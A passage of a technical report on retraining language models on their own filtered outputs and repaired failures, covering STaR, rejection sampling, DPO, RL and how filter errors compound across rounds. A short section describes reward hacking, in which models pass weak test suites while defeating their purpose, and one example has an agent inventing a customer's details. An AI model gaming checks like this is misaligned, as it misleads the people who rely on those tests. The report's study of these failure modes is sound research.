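# Repeatedly retraining a model on its own filtered failures: gains, drift and compounding errors

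## How the training loop works and where it came from

A language model can supply part of its own training material. Developers give the model a set of tasks, collect its attempts, check which ones succeeded and train the model on a selection of the results, then repeat the process with the new model. Such loops are called self-training, expert iteration or rejection sampling fine-tuning, among other names. In the version described here, developers also use the failed attempts, by sampling again on the same task or by correcting what went wrong. They use the loop to improve skills such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, and to reduce unsafe behaviour. The main hazard is that a mistake in checking can enter the training data and come back in later rounds, because each model produces data for the next one.

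### A small example

Suppose a team has 1,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem once. A program compares the final answers with the answer key, accepts 600 attempts and rejects 400. For the 400 rejected attempts, the team samples the model again, gives it a hint, or asks a person to correct the faulty step, and obtains 150 new solutions that pass the same check. The team trains the model on the 750 accepted solutions, which leaves 250 problems with no training example. The retrained model then attempts all 1,000 problems again. If it solves 680, the next round begins with 320 failures.

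The *policy* is the model being trained. It assigns a probability, written π(y|x), to each possible response y to a prompt x. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, including the reasoning and any actions. The *filter* accepts or rejects rollouts, and may be an answer check, a test suite, a judge model or a person. A *round* is one pass through generating rollouts, filtering them and retraining the policy.

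A *failure* is a rollout that the filter rejects, even if its answer is correct. Suppose an expert reads all 1,000 rollouts and finds 590 correct and 410 wrong. The answer check had accepted 20 of the wrong ones, because faulty reasoning happened to end in the right number, and had rejected 10 of the correct ones, because the answer was in an unexpected format. The filter's *blind-spot rate* β, the share of wrong rollouts that it accepts, is 20/410, or about 5%. Its *false-reject rate* f, the share of correct rollouts that it rejects, is 10/590, or just under 2%.

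### What retraining does to the policy

The simplest way to retrain is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given responses word by word. Training lowers the loss

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Every token in the example becomes more probable in its context, whether or not it was a good one.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a dispreferred one y⁻. Its loss is

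−log σ( c · [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] ),

where σ is the logistic function, π₀ is a fixed reference model, usually the starting point of training, and c is a constant that governs how closely the policy stays near that reference. Only the difference between the two terms matters. The loss can therefore fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the dispreferred one loses more.

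In *reinforcement learning* (RL), each rollout receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm changes the policy to raise the average reward. It usually alternates quickly between sampling a small batch of rollouts and making a few updates.

Studies of this method often use two measures of success. *Pass@1* is ordinary accuracy, the chance that a single attempt is correct. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.1, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 65% of the time. So many of the 400 failures in the example may be problems the model can solve, but not reliably.

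### Three meanings of "training on failures"

The phrase can mean training on *later successes at failed prompts*. The team samples more rollouts on the 400 failed problems and keeps those that the filter accepts. The responses still come from the policy itself, but the number of samples needed rises steeply with difficulty. A problem with a success rate of one in a thousand needs a thousand samples on average for one success. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) makes the same point about very difficult prompts, where the acceptance probability is close to zero.

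Training on failures can also mean training on *corrected versions of failures*. A person, a stronger model or the same model with a hint writes a good response where the first attempt went wrong. This can provide training examples for problems that resampling doesn't solve, but the model would rarely have written the corrected responses on its own. This report calls both resampled and corrected examples *repaired failures*.

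Finally, failures can be used to train the model on what to avoid. In DPO, they are the dispreferred responses in each pair. In reinforcement learning, they receive a negative reward, which Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe as "unlearning" in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They suggest that this may be less stable than training on successes when the only signal is whether the final answer was right, since a failed solution can contain many sound steps.

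None of these methods trains the model to imitate its raw failures. SFT on a rejected rollout makes that rollout more probable, so feeding the 400 failures into SFT unchanged would train the model to repeat them.

The best-known loops make little use of failures. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out in *V-STaR* that these loops discard incorrect solutions, which can be most of what the model produces on hard tasks. The training set then favours problems the model can already solve. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) counted how often each problem in a set of science questions entered training over ten rounds. Easy problems entered 10 to 13 times, and hard ones once or twice. Across six data sets, 72.4% of the problems in the least-trained quarter were still there three rounds later. This persistence is a practical reason to repair failures instead of waiting for a better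 model to solve them.

### From pseudo-labels to expert iteration

The oldest version of the loop trained classifiers. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, count it among the earliest approaches to learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. A classifier learns from the labelled examples and predicts labels for the rest. Its most confident predictions become *pseudo-labels*, and a new classifier trains on the real labels and the pseudo-labels together. Selection is essential because, as Amini and colleagues note, if every prediction became a label after the first round, the next classifier would perform just as the first one did.

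Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied the idea to deep neural networks, and *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) credits this as the first such use in deep learning for vision. Lee treated the most probable class for each unlabelled image as its true label. With 600 labelled handwritten digits, this cut the test error from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee recalculated the pseudo-labels at every weight update, so the process had no separate rounds, but new labels still depended on old predictions. Nothing outside the model checks a confident mistake. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) calls overfitting to a network's own incorrect labels *confirmation bias*, and the survey by Amini and colleagues describes "snowball effects" in which labelling mistakes cascade.

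*Expert iteration* added a source of better answers. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a neural network, the apprentice, to play the board game Hex. In positions from the apprentice's own games, a slow tree search, the expert, chose a stronger move. The apprentice learned to imitate these moves, then guided the next search towards promising ones. Search guided by their strongest imitation network won 97% of games against plain search, while plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The gain from each round is limited by how much better the search plays than the apprentice and how much of that advantage the apprentice can learn.

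Language-model loops usually replace the tree search with a cruder step, sampling many responses and filtering them. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) draws this parallel for its own multi-round method, ReST-EM. The policy and filter together act as the expert, because accepted responses are better on average than unfiltered ones.

### STaR and rejection sampling fine-tuning

The reference point for language models is the Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *STaR* to teach a model to write out its reasoning when the training data contain only final answers. Its basic loop runs as follows.

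1. The developers take a pretrained model and a set of problems with known answers. They place a few worked examples, for instance ten, before each problem, so that the model writes its reasoning before it answers.
2. The current model writes one solution per problem, taking the most probable token at each step.
3. The filter keeps a solution if its final answer matches the known one. It does not check the reasoning.
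4. The developers fine-tune the *original* pretrained model on the solutions they kept.
5. The resulting model writes the solutions for the next round, and the process repeats until accuracy stops rising.

The full method also gives the model the correct answer as a hint on problems it failed. Without hints, the model stops improving once it solves no new training problems, because the problems it fails provide no training signal.

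Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the loop without hints reached 68.8%. The same model scored 36.6% with worked examples and no training, and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% after 36 rounds. By then, the loop had produced usable training data from only 25.0% of the GSM8K training problems. Zelikman and colleagues also observed that when they stopped showing the model worked examples in later rounds, its reasoning looked less and less like those examples. They called this "drift". In wider use, *drift* means any change in behaviour over rounds that the training was not meant to produce.

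A year later, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler procedure, *rejection sampling fine-tuning*, in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model on GSM8K, sampled up to 100 solutions per training question and discarded those with wrong answers or wrong arithmetic. They kept one of the remaining solutions for each distinct list of equations, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the original data plus these solutions. For LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and to 49.3% when the solutions came from several models. The 33-billion-parameter version gained nothing (54.6% before, 54.5% after). It produced 88.7 correct solutions per question out of 100, but on average only 2.78 distinct ones, against 5.25 for the smaller model. Additional solutions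 helped mainly when they reached the answer in a new way.

Yuan and colleagues ran one round of rejection sampling fine-tuning. Later authors, including Koh and colleagues, use that term and "STaR" as synonyms, but the number of rounds matters for studying drift and accumulated error, because a single round cannot show whether a mistake returns in the next. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as an automated process that reuses the results of earlier stages for later updates, which requires more than one round. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes loops that train a model's weights on self-generated data from systems that improve during deployment, many of which only revise outputs, prompts or tools. If the weights stay fixed, no error can pass through them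 to a later model. The survey also concludes that self-training works where answers can be checked and degrades where they cannot.

The loop is still used, often as one stage among several. Koh and colleagues report that the training of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 includes a STaR stage alongside reinforcement learning. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes a computer-operating agent trained in the same two phases, with several rounds of SFT on verified action sequences followed by reinforcement learning.

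Every multi-round loop must also start each round from some model. It can *restart*, training from the original model each round as STaR does, or *continue* training the previous round's model. The choice of data is separate. STaR trains only on the latest round's solutions, whereas *CUA-Master* restarts the weights but adds each round's data to everything collected before. Its stated reason for restarting is to avoid "optimization drift".

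### The link to reinforcement learning

Filtered retraining and reinforcement learning look like different techniques, but at the start of each round they push the policy in the same direction. Let the reward R be 1 if the filter accepts a rollout y and 0 if it rejects it. The average reward is then the acceptance rate p, and

p = Σ π(y|x) R(y), summed over all possible rollouts.

To raise p, an algorithm follows its gradient, written ∇, with respect to the model's weights. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient is

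∇p = Σ π(y|x) R(y) ∇log π(y|x) = E[R ∇log π].

This is the *policy gradient*, and E is the average over rollouts from the current policy. Every rejected rollout has R = 0 and drops out of the sum. What remains is the share of accepted rollouts times the average over those rollouts:

E[R ∇log π] = p · E[∇log π | accepted].

The last factor is the direction in which SFT on the accepted rollouts moves the weights. In the small example, the policy gradient estimated from the 1,000 first attempts is 0.6 times the average SFT gradient on the 600 accepted attempts. Zelikman and colleagues wrote out this gradient for STaR and noted that filtering out a rollout is equivalent to setting its term in the gradient to zero.

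Many reinforcement learning algorithms subtract a baseline b, such as the average reward, from the reward R. Rejected rollouts then have a negative weight, so the update makes them less likely. If b does not depend on the individual rollout, the expected gradient is unchanged, because the average of ∇log π over the policy's own rollouts is zero. The baseline does change how noisy the gradient estimate is in a finite batch.

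R records whether a sample passed the filter, not whether it is correct, so both methods raise the rate at which samples pass. If reinforcement learning against a weak test suite leads to *reward hacking*, where solutions pass the tests in a way that defeats their purpose, then SFT on rollouts that passed the same suite also pushes the model towards those solutions, provided that they occur among the samples. Evidence from reinforcement learning is therefore relevant to filtered retraining.

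The equality holds only while the data come from the current policy. After one update, the stored rollouts belong to an older policy. Strict agreement would require new data after every gradient step, as Xiong and colleagues point out. Reinforcement learning methods commonly correct for the gap by weighting each token with the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and limit that ratio when it is far from 1. Plain SFT keeps fitting the older policy's accepted rollouts without this correction, and once the model matches them, further training has no effect until new rollouts are sampled. Training only on accepted rollouts also makes SFT stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) observes that removing the negative examples leaves an objective with an upper bound, whereas an algorithm that keeps lowering the probability of stored failures can wreck the model.

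When another model corrects the failures, the corrected data doesn't come from the policy being trained. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes SFT on such data as an *off-policy* algorithm, meaning one that learns from another policy's behaviour, and it gives every example a weight of 1.

How closely the two methods match in practice depends on how often the loop samples. Xiong and colleagues compared them on mathematics problems, using a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that began at 23.6% average accuracy over three benchmarks. Training on accepted rollouts alone raised this to 52.3%, or 56.1% with the probability-ratio correction. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each rollout against others on the same prompt, reached 56.3%. The accepted-only method learned faster at first, but its outputs quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook it. Each iteration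 drew fresh rollouts for 1,024 prompts and made only a few updates before the next. A team that samples once, trains for thousands of steps and repeats this three times is much further from the conditions under which the equality holds, and should expect the methods to be less alike.

### Errors within one attempt and errors across rounds

The term "compounding error" refers to two different processes. One happens within a single attempt at a long task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) analysed it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* for policies that learn by copying an expert. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters. After its first mistake, it may be in a situation that the expert never encountered and its training didn't cover, so it errs again. Over T steps, the expected number of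 mistakes can grow as T²ε. With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, that bound is 4 mistakes. If the policy kept the same error rate in the situations it actually reaches, the expected number would be Tε, or 0.2.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), resembles the retraining loop. The current policy acts, and the algorithm records the situations the policy reaches. An expert supplies the right action for each one. A new policy trains on these corrections together with all earlier data, and the cycle repeats. Under their assumptions, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies makes a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to T rather than T².

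That guarantee depends on the outside expert. In their driving-game experiment a person supplied the steering corrections, and in a Super Mario game a near-optimal planner chose the moves. Most filtered loops have no such expert. A filter accepts or rejects each rollout as a whole, and the policy writes many of the repairs itself. Expert iteration lies in between, because its expert is a search that the apprentice helps to guide. Anthony and colleagues note that their online version becomes DAgger if the expert stops improving.

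In the other process, which runs from one model to the next, an error in one round makes the same or a related error more likely in later rounds. From here on, *compounding error* means this process. Suppose that 20 of the 600 accepted solutions use an invalid shortcut that happens to give the right number. SFT makes the shortcut more probable. The next model uses it on more problems, the filter accepts some of those solutions, and the shortcut takes up a larger share of the next training set. Restarting from the original weights does not by itself prevent this, because those weights are then trained on the previous model's output. Other changes, such as the loss of variety known as model collapse, can also carry over between rounds, even when no single answer is wrong.

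Either process can occur without the other. Lee's digit classifier makes one decision per image, so its errors can't build up over a long episode, but training on its own false labels can lead it to produce more of them. A driving policy trained only once, on a person's demonstrations, can still leave the road a few seconds after its first bad turn.

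## Turning failed attempts into training examples

In the small example, filtering the first attempts left 400 problems without a usable solution. Methods for turning these failures into training examples differ in how much sampling and outside help they need, and in the kind of mistake they let into the training data.

### Sampling again until an attempt passes

The simplest repair is to sample the failed problems again. This needs no hints and no stronger model, but it can take many attempts. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance of at least one pass in 8 samples is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. With 32 samples the chance is about 81%, and reaching 95% takes 59 samples.

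Easy problems therefore make up most of the training set unless the team shifts its sampling budget toward hard ones. Suppose the model solves 600 of the 1,000 problems 90% of the time and the other 400 only 5% of the time. Eight attempts at each problem yield about 4,320 accepted solutions to the easy problems and 160 to the hard ones. The hard problems are 40% of the tasks but less than 4% of the training examples. Keeping at most one solution per problem leaves about 600 easy examples and 135 hard ones, which raises the hard problems' share to about 18%. Sampling each hard problem 32 times would produce solutions to about 322 of them, but it would add 9,600 samples to the original 8,000.

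*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) calls this imbalance the *Matthew effect*, after the biblical line that those who have will be given more. The paper covers vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The original problems were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, but in the data that the model generated for itself, the easiest level made up 51.1% and the hardest was nearly absent. The share of hard problems shrank further over five rounds. Koh and colleagues found that easy problems persisted similarly in text-only loops, where 91.2% of the problems in the most-trained quarter were still there three rounds later.

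Resampling is also limited because it can only find solutions that the model already produces occasionally. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compared self-training with training on solutions from a stronger teacher. On problems where the original model did badly, the self-trained models gained between 0 and 2 problems per run, while the models with a teacher gained between 8 and 11. Every problem that self-training newly solved at pass@1 had already been solvable at pass@k. Only nine problems were informative for that last finding, so it is weak evidence for a general rule, but it agrees with the expectation that self-training makes rare successes more frequent and adds very little else.

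### Shifting the sampling budget

AdaSTaR, Koh and colleagues' method, evens out how often each problem enters training. For each problem, it records the last round in which the model attempted it and the share of those attempts that passed. It picks the problems that have waited longest, breaking ties in favor of those with the lowest success rate. Both numbers come from attempts the loop already makes, so tracking them adds almost no computation.

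A second rule delays the hard problems while the model is weak. If accuracy on the training problems is α, the algorithm updates the records of only the top α² share of the problems it has just attempted (a quarter at 50% accuracy). The rest, which tend to be easier, keep their old records, so they stay near the front of the queue and soon come up again. This repetition fades as accuracy rises. On six data sets, AdaSTaR matched or beat the accuracy of every other loop in the comparison, and it used 58.6% less training compute on average than the most accurate alternative. The reduction in compute is more impressive than the accuracy gains, which were often small (73.8% against 73.2% on science questions, for example).

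Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HS-STAR*, direct the sampling budget at problems of medium difficulty. They first sampled 100 solutions to each problem and defined *boundary* problems as the ones the model solved between 12.5% and 87.5% of the time. Training on these alone worked slightly better than training on all the problems.

Drawing 100 samples per problem takes too much compute for routine use, so the HS-STaR method estimates difficulty from a few trials. With a budget of 8 samples per problem, the model first makes 3 attempts at each one, and a separate reward model scores the reasoning steps. A problem is too easy if all three attempts pass with high scores, and too hard if all three fail with low scores. The remaining budget, 5 samples for every problem in the full set, goes to the problems in between. If half of the problems are in that group, each of them receives 10 further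 attempts.

Xiong, Xu and colleagues ran three full rounds, each using 7,500 new problems and continuing training from the previous round's model. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that started at 40.9%.

| Where the additional samples went | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally to all problems | 44.2 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
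| Boundary problems | 45.6 | 46.6 | 47.5 |
| Easiest problems only | 42.0 | 43.0 | 44.2 |
| Hardest problems only | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.2 |

Using the sampling budget on the hardest problems did worse than dividing it equally among all problems, and the gap grew from 2.5 points to 3.5. One likely reason is that problems the model almost never solves produce almost no training examples, however many samples they receive.

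AdaSTaR would give higher priority to the problem with a 5% success rate. HS-STaR would probably set it aside unless the reward model scored the reasoning highly, because all three trial attempts would fail 86% of the time. Evidence from continuous reinforcement learning suggests caution with very hard problems, at least for small models. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the three easier levels of a mathematics data set, and another on all five. On Level 4 problems, the model trained only on the easier levels scored 29.0%, and the one trained on all five scored 24.9%. A model trained on a random subset of the same size as the easy one did worse than the model trained on the full set, so the shorter training does not explain the difference.

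A reasonable policy is to spend extra samples on problems the model occasionally solves and to use another kind of repair for those it almost never solves. The groups need re-estimating each round because problems move from one to the other as the model improves.

### Why a pass on a hard problem is less trustworthy

Suppose that on one problem the model reasons soundly and reaches the right answer in 1% of its attempts. In another 2%, it makes a mistake but still reaches the right answer, by guessing or because two errors cancel out. An answer check accepts both kinds, so two thirds of the accepted solutions are right only by luck.

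More sampling does not reduce the share of lucky solutions. With 100 such problems and 32 attempts at each, the team can expect about 32 sound solutions and 64 lucky ones, and doubling the samples doubles both. On an easy problem where 2% of attempts still pass by luck but 80% are sound, only one accepted solution in 41 is lucky. On the hard problems, the filter accepts only about 2% of wrong attempts, which would look like a good blind-spot rate, but there are so many wrong attempts that the accepted ones outnumber the sound solutions.

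Koh and colleagues measured this effect by comparing ordinary sampling with a version of AdaSTaR that favoured hard problems without the rule that limits them. They took 100 accepted solutions per method from each of four data sets and used GPT-4o to look for flawed reasoning behind correct answers. Favouring hard problems raised the rate of such solutions by 9% on average. The labels come from a model and the samples are small, but the rate changed in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

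Averaged over six data sets, accuracy fell from 75.9% with ordinary sampling to 68.3% when sampling favoured hard problems. Nearly all of the drop came from one set of causal reasoning questions, where accuracy fell from 94.2% to 52.4%. Those questions have yes-or-no answers, so a guess is correct about half the time. When guessing is that easy, a team has good reason to check the reasoning as well as the answer before training on hard problems.

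### Showing the answer or a hint

If the model almost never solves a problem, developers can make the problem easier while collecting solutions. STaR does this with *rationalization*, in which developers add the correct answer to the prompt after a failed attempt and have the model try again. If the new solution ends in that answer, they train the model on the original prompt and the new solution, as though it had solved the problem unaided. This requires one more sample per failure and works even when ordinary resampling finds no correct solution.

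Rationalization removes most of the answer check's value, because the model already has the answer and can write a few plausible steps before copying it. Passing without sound reasoning, which previously took luck and had a 2% chance, becomes easy. Koh and colleagues switched rationalization off for both of their mathematics data sets because it clearly lowered accuracy. They also note that several later versions of STaR draw more samples per problem and give no hints.

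Methods from 2026 usually give the model less than the full answer. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests one such method, HINT, on agents that use software tools. After each attempt, the model reads the complete record and the outcome, then writes a short diagnosis of each step, sometimes with a corrected action. In one case, an agent in a simulated shop had invented a customer's details and searched for them. The shop's system replied only that it had found no such user, but the model's diagnosis was that the agent had chosen the wrong tool.

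HINT gives the diagnosis to a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model, which assigns new probabilities to the tokens of the original action. It then trains the model itself, the student, to match those probabilities without the diagnosis as input. This is *self-distillation*, since the teacher and the student are versions of the same model. HINT does not train the student to copy the diagnosis or the correction.

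One of the researchers labelled 75 of these self-written hints by hand and found 58.6% correct and 9.3% partly correct. About a third were either incorrect (17.3%) or contained nothing the model could use (14.7%). Some relied on information that the agent could not have had at that step. Others attributed an earlier mistake to the most recent step, or gave a confident correction that nothing in the record supported.

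The harm such hints do depends on how the training uses them. On τ-bench Retail, a benchmark of 115 test tasks for customer-service agents, an untrained four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model succeeded 27.2% of the time. HINT raised this to 34.9%. Direct imitation of the corrected actions reached only 29.1%, because the model also learned to copy the wrong corrections. When the teacher saw a complete successful demonstration instead of a diagnosis, success fell to 22.5%, below the untrained model's rate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher rewarding actions that matched the demonstration, whether or not they suited the student's situation.

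The two weaker results come from single training runs, but the drop with full demonstrations also appeared on two other benchmarks and with a larger model. The experiment was one pass of continuous training, so it does not show how wrong hints affect training over several rounds. The imitation test trained on the corrected actions without checking them first. A loop that carries out each corrected attempt and filters the result would catch some of the bad corrections.

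HINT also used less compute than GRPO, at 4.87 GPU-hours against 9.60. It needed one attempt per task instead of eight, although each attempt took more compute because of the diagnosis and the teacher's scoring.

A stronger model can write the hints instead. *MENTOR* (Yue, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds hints to reinforcement learning when all four attempts at a problem fail. One agent diagnoses the shared mistake, a second writes a hint, a third judges it and a fourth revises it if necessary. If the hint keeps failing the check, a fixed fallback replaces it. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter student reached 75.8% accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 67.2% for GRPO alone. But the agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter model, more than twenty times the size of the student, and they could see the correct answer. Part of the gain may therefore come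 from the larger model's knowledge. A team whose own model is already the strongest available could not get that part of the gain.

MENTOR leaves the hint in the prompt while the student trains. *Teach to Learn* (2026) reports that this can improve the model's ability to solve problems with hints more than its ability to solve them without, a problem it calls *hinted reward shift*. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the updates from hinted and unhinted attempts were often nearly perpendicular, so progress on one did little for the other. Giving several hints per failed problem brought faster gains at first, but accuracy on the original problems later fell, whereas with one hint it rose more slowly but kept rising.

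The proposed remedy, HATCH, gives hinted attempts less weight as the model solves more problems on its own. It beat the best competing method by 1.02, 2.84 and 4.32 percentage points on models with 1, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, in experiments that also used continuous reinforcement learning. STaR avoids the mismatch by deleting the hint before training, but it then trains the model on solutions it would rarely write without the hint.

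### Repairing from the point of error

A failed solution may be correct up to a certain step. Keeping that part and regenerating the rest saves tokens and lets the model practise recovering from its own mistakes. Ordinary rejection sampling offers less of this practice because it discards every attempt in which the model made a mistake and didn't recover. Reusing partial solutions is similar to DAgger, which collects corrections in situations the policy itself reaches.

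Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, use a simple version that needs neither a hint nor a second model:

1. The model makes 8 attempts at each of 3,000 difficult mathematics problems.
2. The program cuts each failed attempt in half and discards the second part.
3. The model writes 5 new continuations from the cut, and the filter keeps those that reach the right answer.
4. The developers fine-tune the model on the new continuation only. The first half serves as context and adds nothing to the loss.

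The last step keeps SFT from reinforcing any mistake in the retained half.

One round of the recovery method raised a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, from 30.0% to 37.5%. Rejection sampling with the same number of training examples, 6,000, reached 34.7%. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the recovery method raised accuracy from 37.6% to 47.8%, and rejection sampling raised it to 46.7%, so most of the improvement on Minerva came from ordinary training on successes. The comparison also doesn't account for the compute used to produce the examples, and the recovery method needs a second stage of sampling.

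Its characteristic weakness is that it cuts at a fixed point, regardless of where the mistake is. If the model went wrong in the second half, the first half is sound and the method only resamples the ending. If it went wrong earlier, the new continuation has to correct the mistake or reach the answer by luck. No single cut was best on every benchmark. Cutting at three quarters of the length instead of half raised the score on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 60.0%, but lowered it on AIME 2025 from 37.5% to 35.8% and on one programming benchmark from 41.2% to 38.5%.

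Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Evolving Errors*, try to locate the mistake in a failed attempt. Their method, AIR-OPD, gives a model the attempt and a reference solution. This model quotes the first flawed step word for word and writes guidance for correcting it. Simple rules remove guidance that reveals the final answer. The student model then tries again with the guidance. If it fails, it receives new guidance for its latest mistake, up to three times.

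Training then works much as in HINT, with a teacher that receives the guidance and a student that does not. Training covers only the part of the attempt from the flawed step to the point where the teacher suggests few further changes. It gives more weight to early repairs than to late ones, and more weight to a repair if the next attempt passes. On three sets of competition problems, AIR-OPD improved average accuracy by up to 3.6 percentage points over the strongest alternative.

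This precision requires a reference solution for every problem. Li, He and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the solutions and kept the 15,650 problems it answered correctly. The precision also depends on the model identifying the first flawed step. If it quotes a sound step instead, training changes good reasoning and may leave the real mistake uncorrected. The hand-labelled hints from the HINT experiment suggest that this will happen fairly often when a small model diagnoses itself.

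### Pairing failures with successes

When the model has both solved and failed the same problem, the two attempts can be paired for DPO without repairing the failure or generating new samples. Pairing also makes easy problems less dominant in the training data. HS-STaR forms as many pairs as the smaller of the two groups allows, so seven successes and one failure give a single pair. With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time yields about 0.8 pairs on average, and one that it solves 5% of the time yields 0.4. Under SFT on accepted solutions, the same two problems would contribute 7.2 and 0.4 examples, so pairing reduces the ratio between them from 18:1 to 2:1.

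HS-STaR also uses its reward model to choose which attempts to pair. It matches the highest-scoring successes with the highest-scoring failures, so the model learns from wrong solutions that look convincing. Even without the shifted budget, DPO did better than SFT on successes alone over three rounds. Xiong, Xu and colleagues report 45.7% against 43.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 22.5% against 22.2% for DeepSeek-Math-7B.

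Both kinds of filter error affect this method. A response that passes by luck becomes the preferred one, and a correct solution in an unexpected format becomes the dispreferred one. If the filter mislabels both members of a pair, training pushes the model toward the worse response.

Failures can also train a separate *verifier*, a model that ranks solutions by how likely they are to be correct. V-STaR (Hosseini et al.) does this in three rounds, sampling 16 solutions per problem in each. It trains the generator on the correct solutions with SFT, and the verifier with DPO on every pairing of a correct and an incorrect solution for each problem. Four correct and twelve incorrect solutions give 48 pairs. At test time, the generator writes many candidates and the verifier picks one.

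Choosing among 64 candidates in this way improved accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points over earlier self-training and verification methods, on mathematics and programming tasks with LLaMA 2 models. Collecting the samples over three rounds also worked better than collecting all 48 at once, because later generators made subtler mistakes for the verifier to learn from. These figures measure the generator and verifier together, with many attempts per problem. Training on failures helps much less when the model gets only one attempt.

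Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier to choose which correct solutions entered the next round of training, and found no substantial gain. The verifier could not replace the generator either, because its own solutions became worse within 2,000 DPO updates even as its ranking improved. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two responses. The same loss improved the model's own solutions in HS-STaR, so the decline is not inevitable, but it is a good reason to measure pass@1 during training as well as how well the model separates good responses from bad.

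### Giving failures a negative weight

If every attempt at a problem failed, DPO gets no pairs from it. A simpler approach puts all the attempts into one training set, with a positive weight on successes and a negative one on failures. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of +1 and −0.2.

Applying a negative weight directly to the SFT loss makes training collapse. A failure with weight −0.2 adds 0.2 log π(y|x) to the loss. This term falls without limit as the failure becomes less probable, so the optimiser can always lower the loss by making a rare failure even rarer. The slope with respect to the probability is 0.2/π, which is 20 when π is 0.01 and 2,000 when π is 0.0001. The updates are increasingly dominated by responses that the model hardly ever produces, and they damage what it learned from its successes.

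RIFT keeps the ordinary logarithmic loss for successes but replaces the logarithm with the probability itself for failures. The failure term becomes 0.2 π(y|x), which can't fall below zero and has a constant slope of 0.2.

In a single round, Liu, Liu and colleagues sampled 8 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B produced 15,941 correct and 8,059 incorrect solutions. RIFT raised its average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 22.5% to 37.0%, while SFT on the correct solutions alone raised it to 25.6%. The advantage was smaller for stronger models. The seven-billion-parameter version averaged 48.7% with RIFT and 45.8% with SFT. Penalty weights of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 gave similar averages, between 36.8% and 37.5%.

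Training on failures may not explain all of the large gain on the small model, since the SFT runs used a learning rate five times as high as the RIFT runs. RIFT also beat DPO, which reached 31.0% on the small model, but that version of DPO paired the model's responses with reference solutions instead of its own successes. RIFT more clearly saves memory compared with DPO, because it does not have to keep a reference model loaded. Its peak use was 20.1 gigabytes, against 43.3 for DPO and 18.1 for SFT on successes.

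RIFT's main fault is that it assigns one weight to a whole attempt, so one wrong step in a twenty-step solution also penalizes the nineteen correct ones. It also penalizes a correct solution that the filter rejected for its format, whereas a loop that trains only on successes would leave that solution out.

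## How the filter's mistakes build up over rounds

Every method in the previous section relies on a filter that makes mistakes. The filter's blind-spot rate β and false-reject rate f determine whether wrong answers die out or spread over several rounds.

### The odds of a wrong answer on one prompt

Suppose the model answers a certain prompt wrongly with probability w. For that prompt alone, let β again be the share of wrong answers the filter accepts, and f the share of correct answers it rejects.

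Out of many attempts, a share wβ is wrong but passes the filter, and a share (1 − w)(1 − f) is correct and passes. The team trains on everything that passes. If the new model reproduces those attempts exactly, in the same proportions, its probability of a wrong answer is

w′ = wβ / [wβ + (1 − w)(1 − f)].

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of a wrong answer are w/(1 − w), so a 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25. Dividing the wrong accepted share by the correct accepted share gives

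w′/(1 − w′) = [w/(1 − w)] × [β/(1 − f)].

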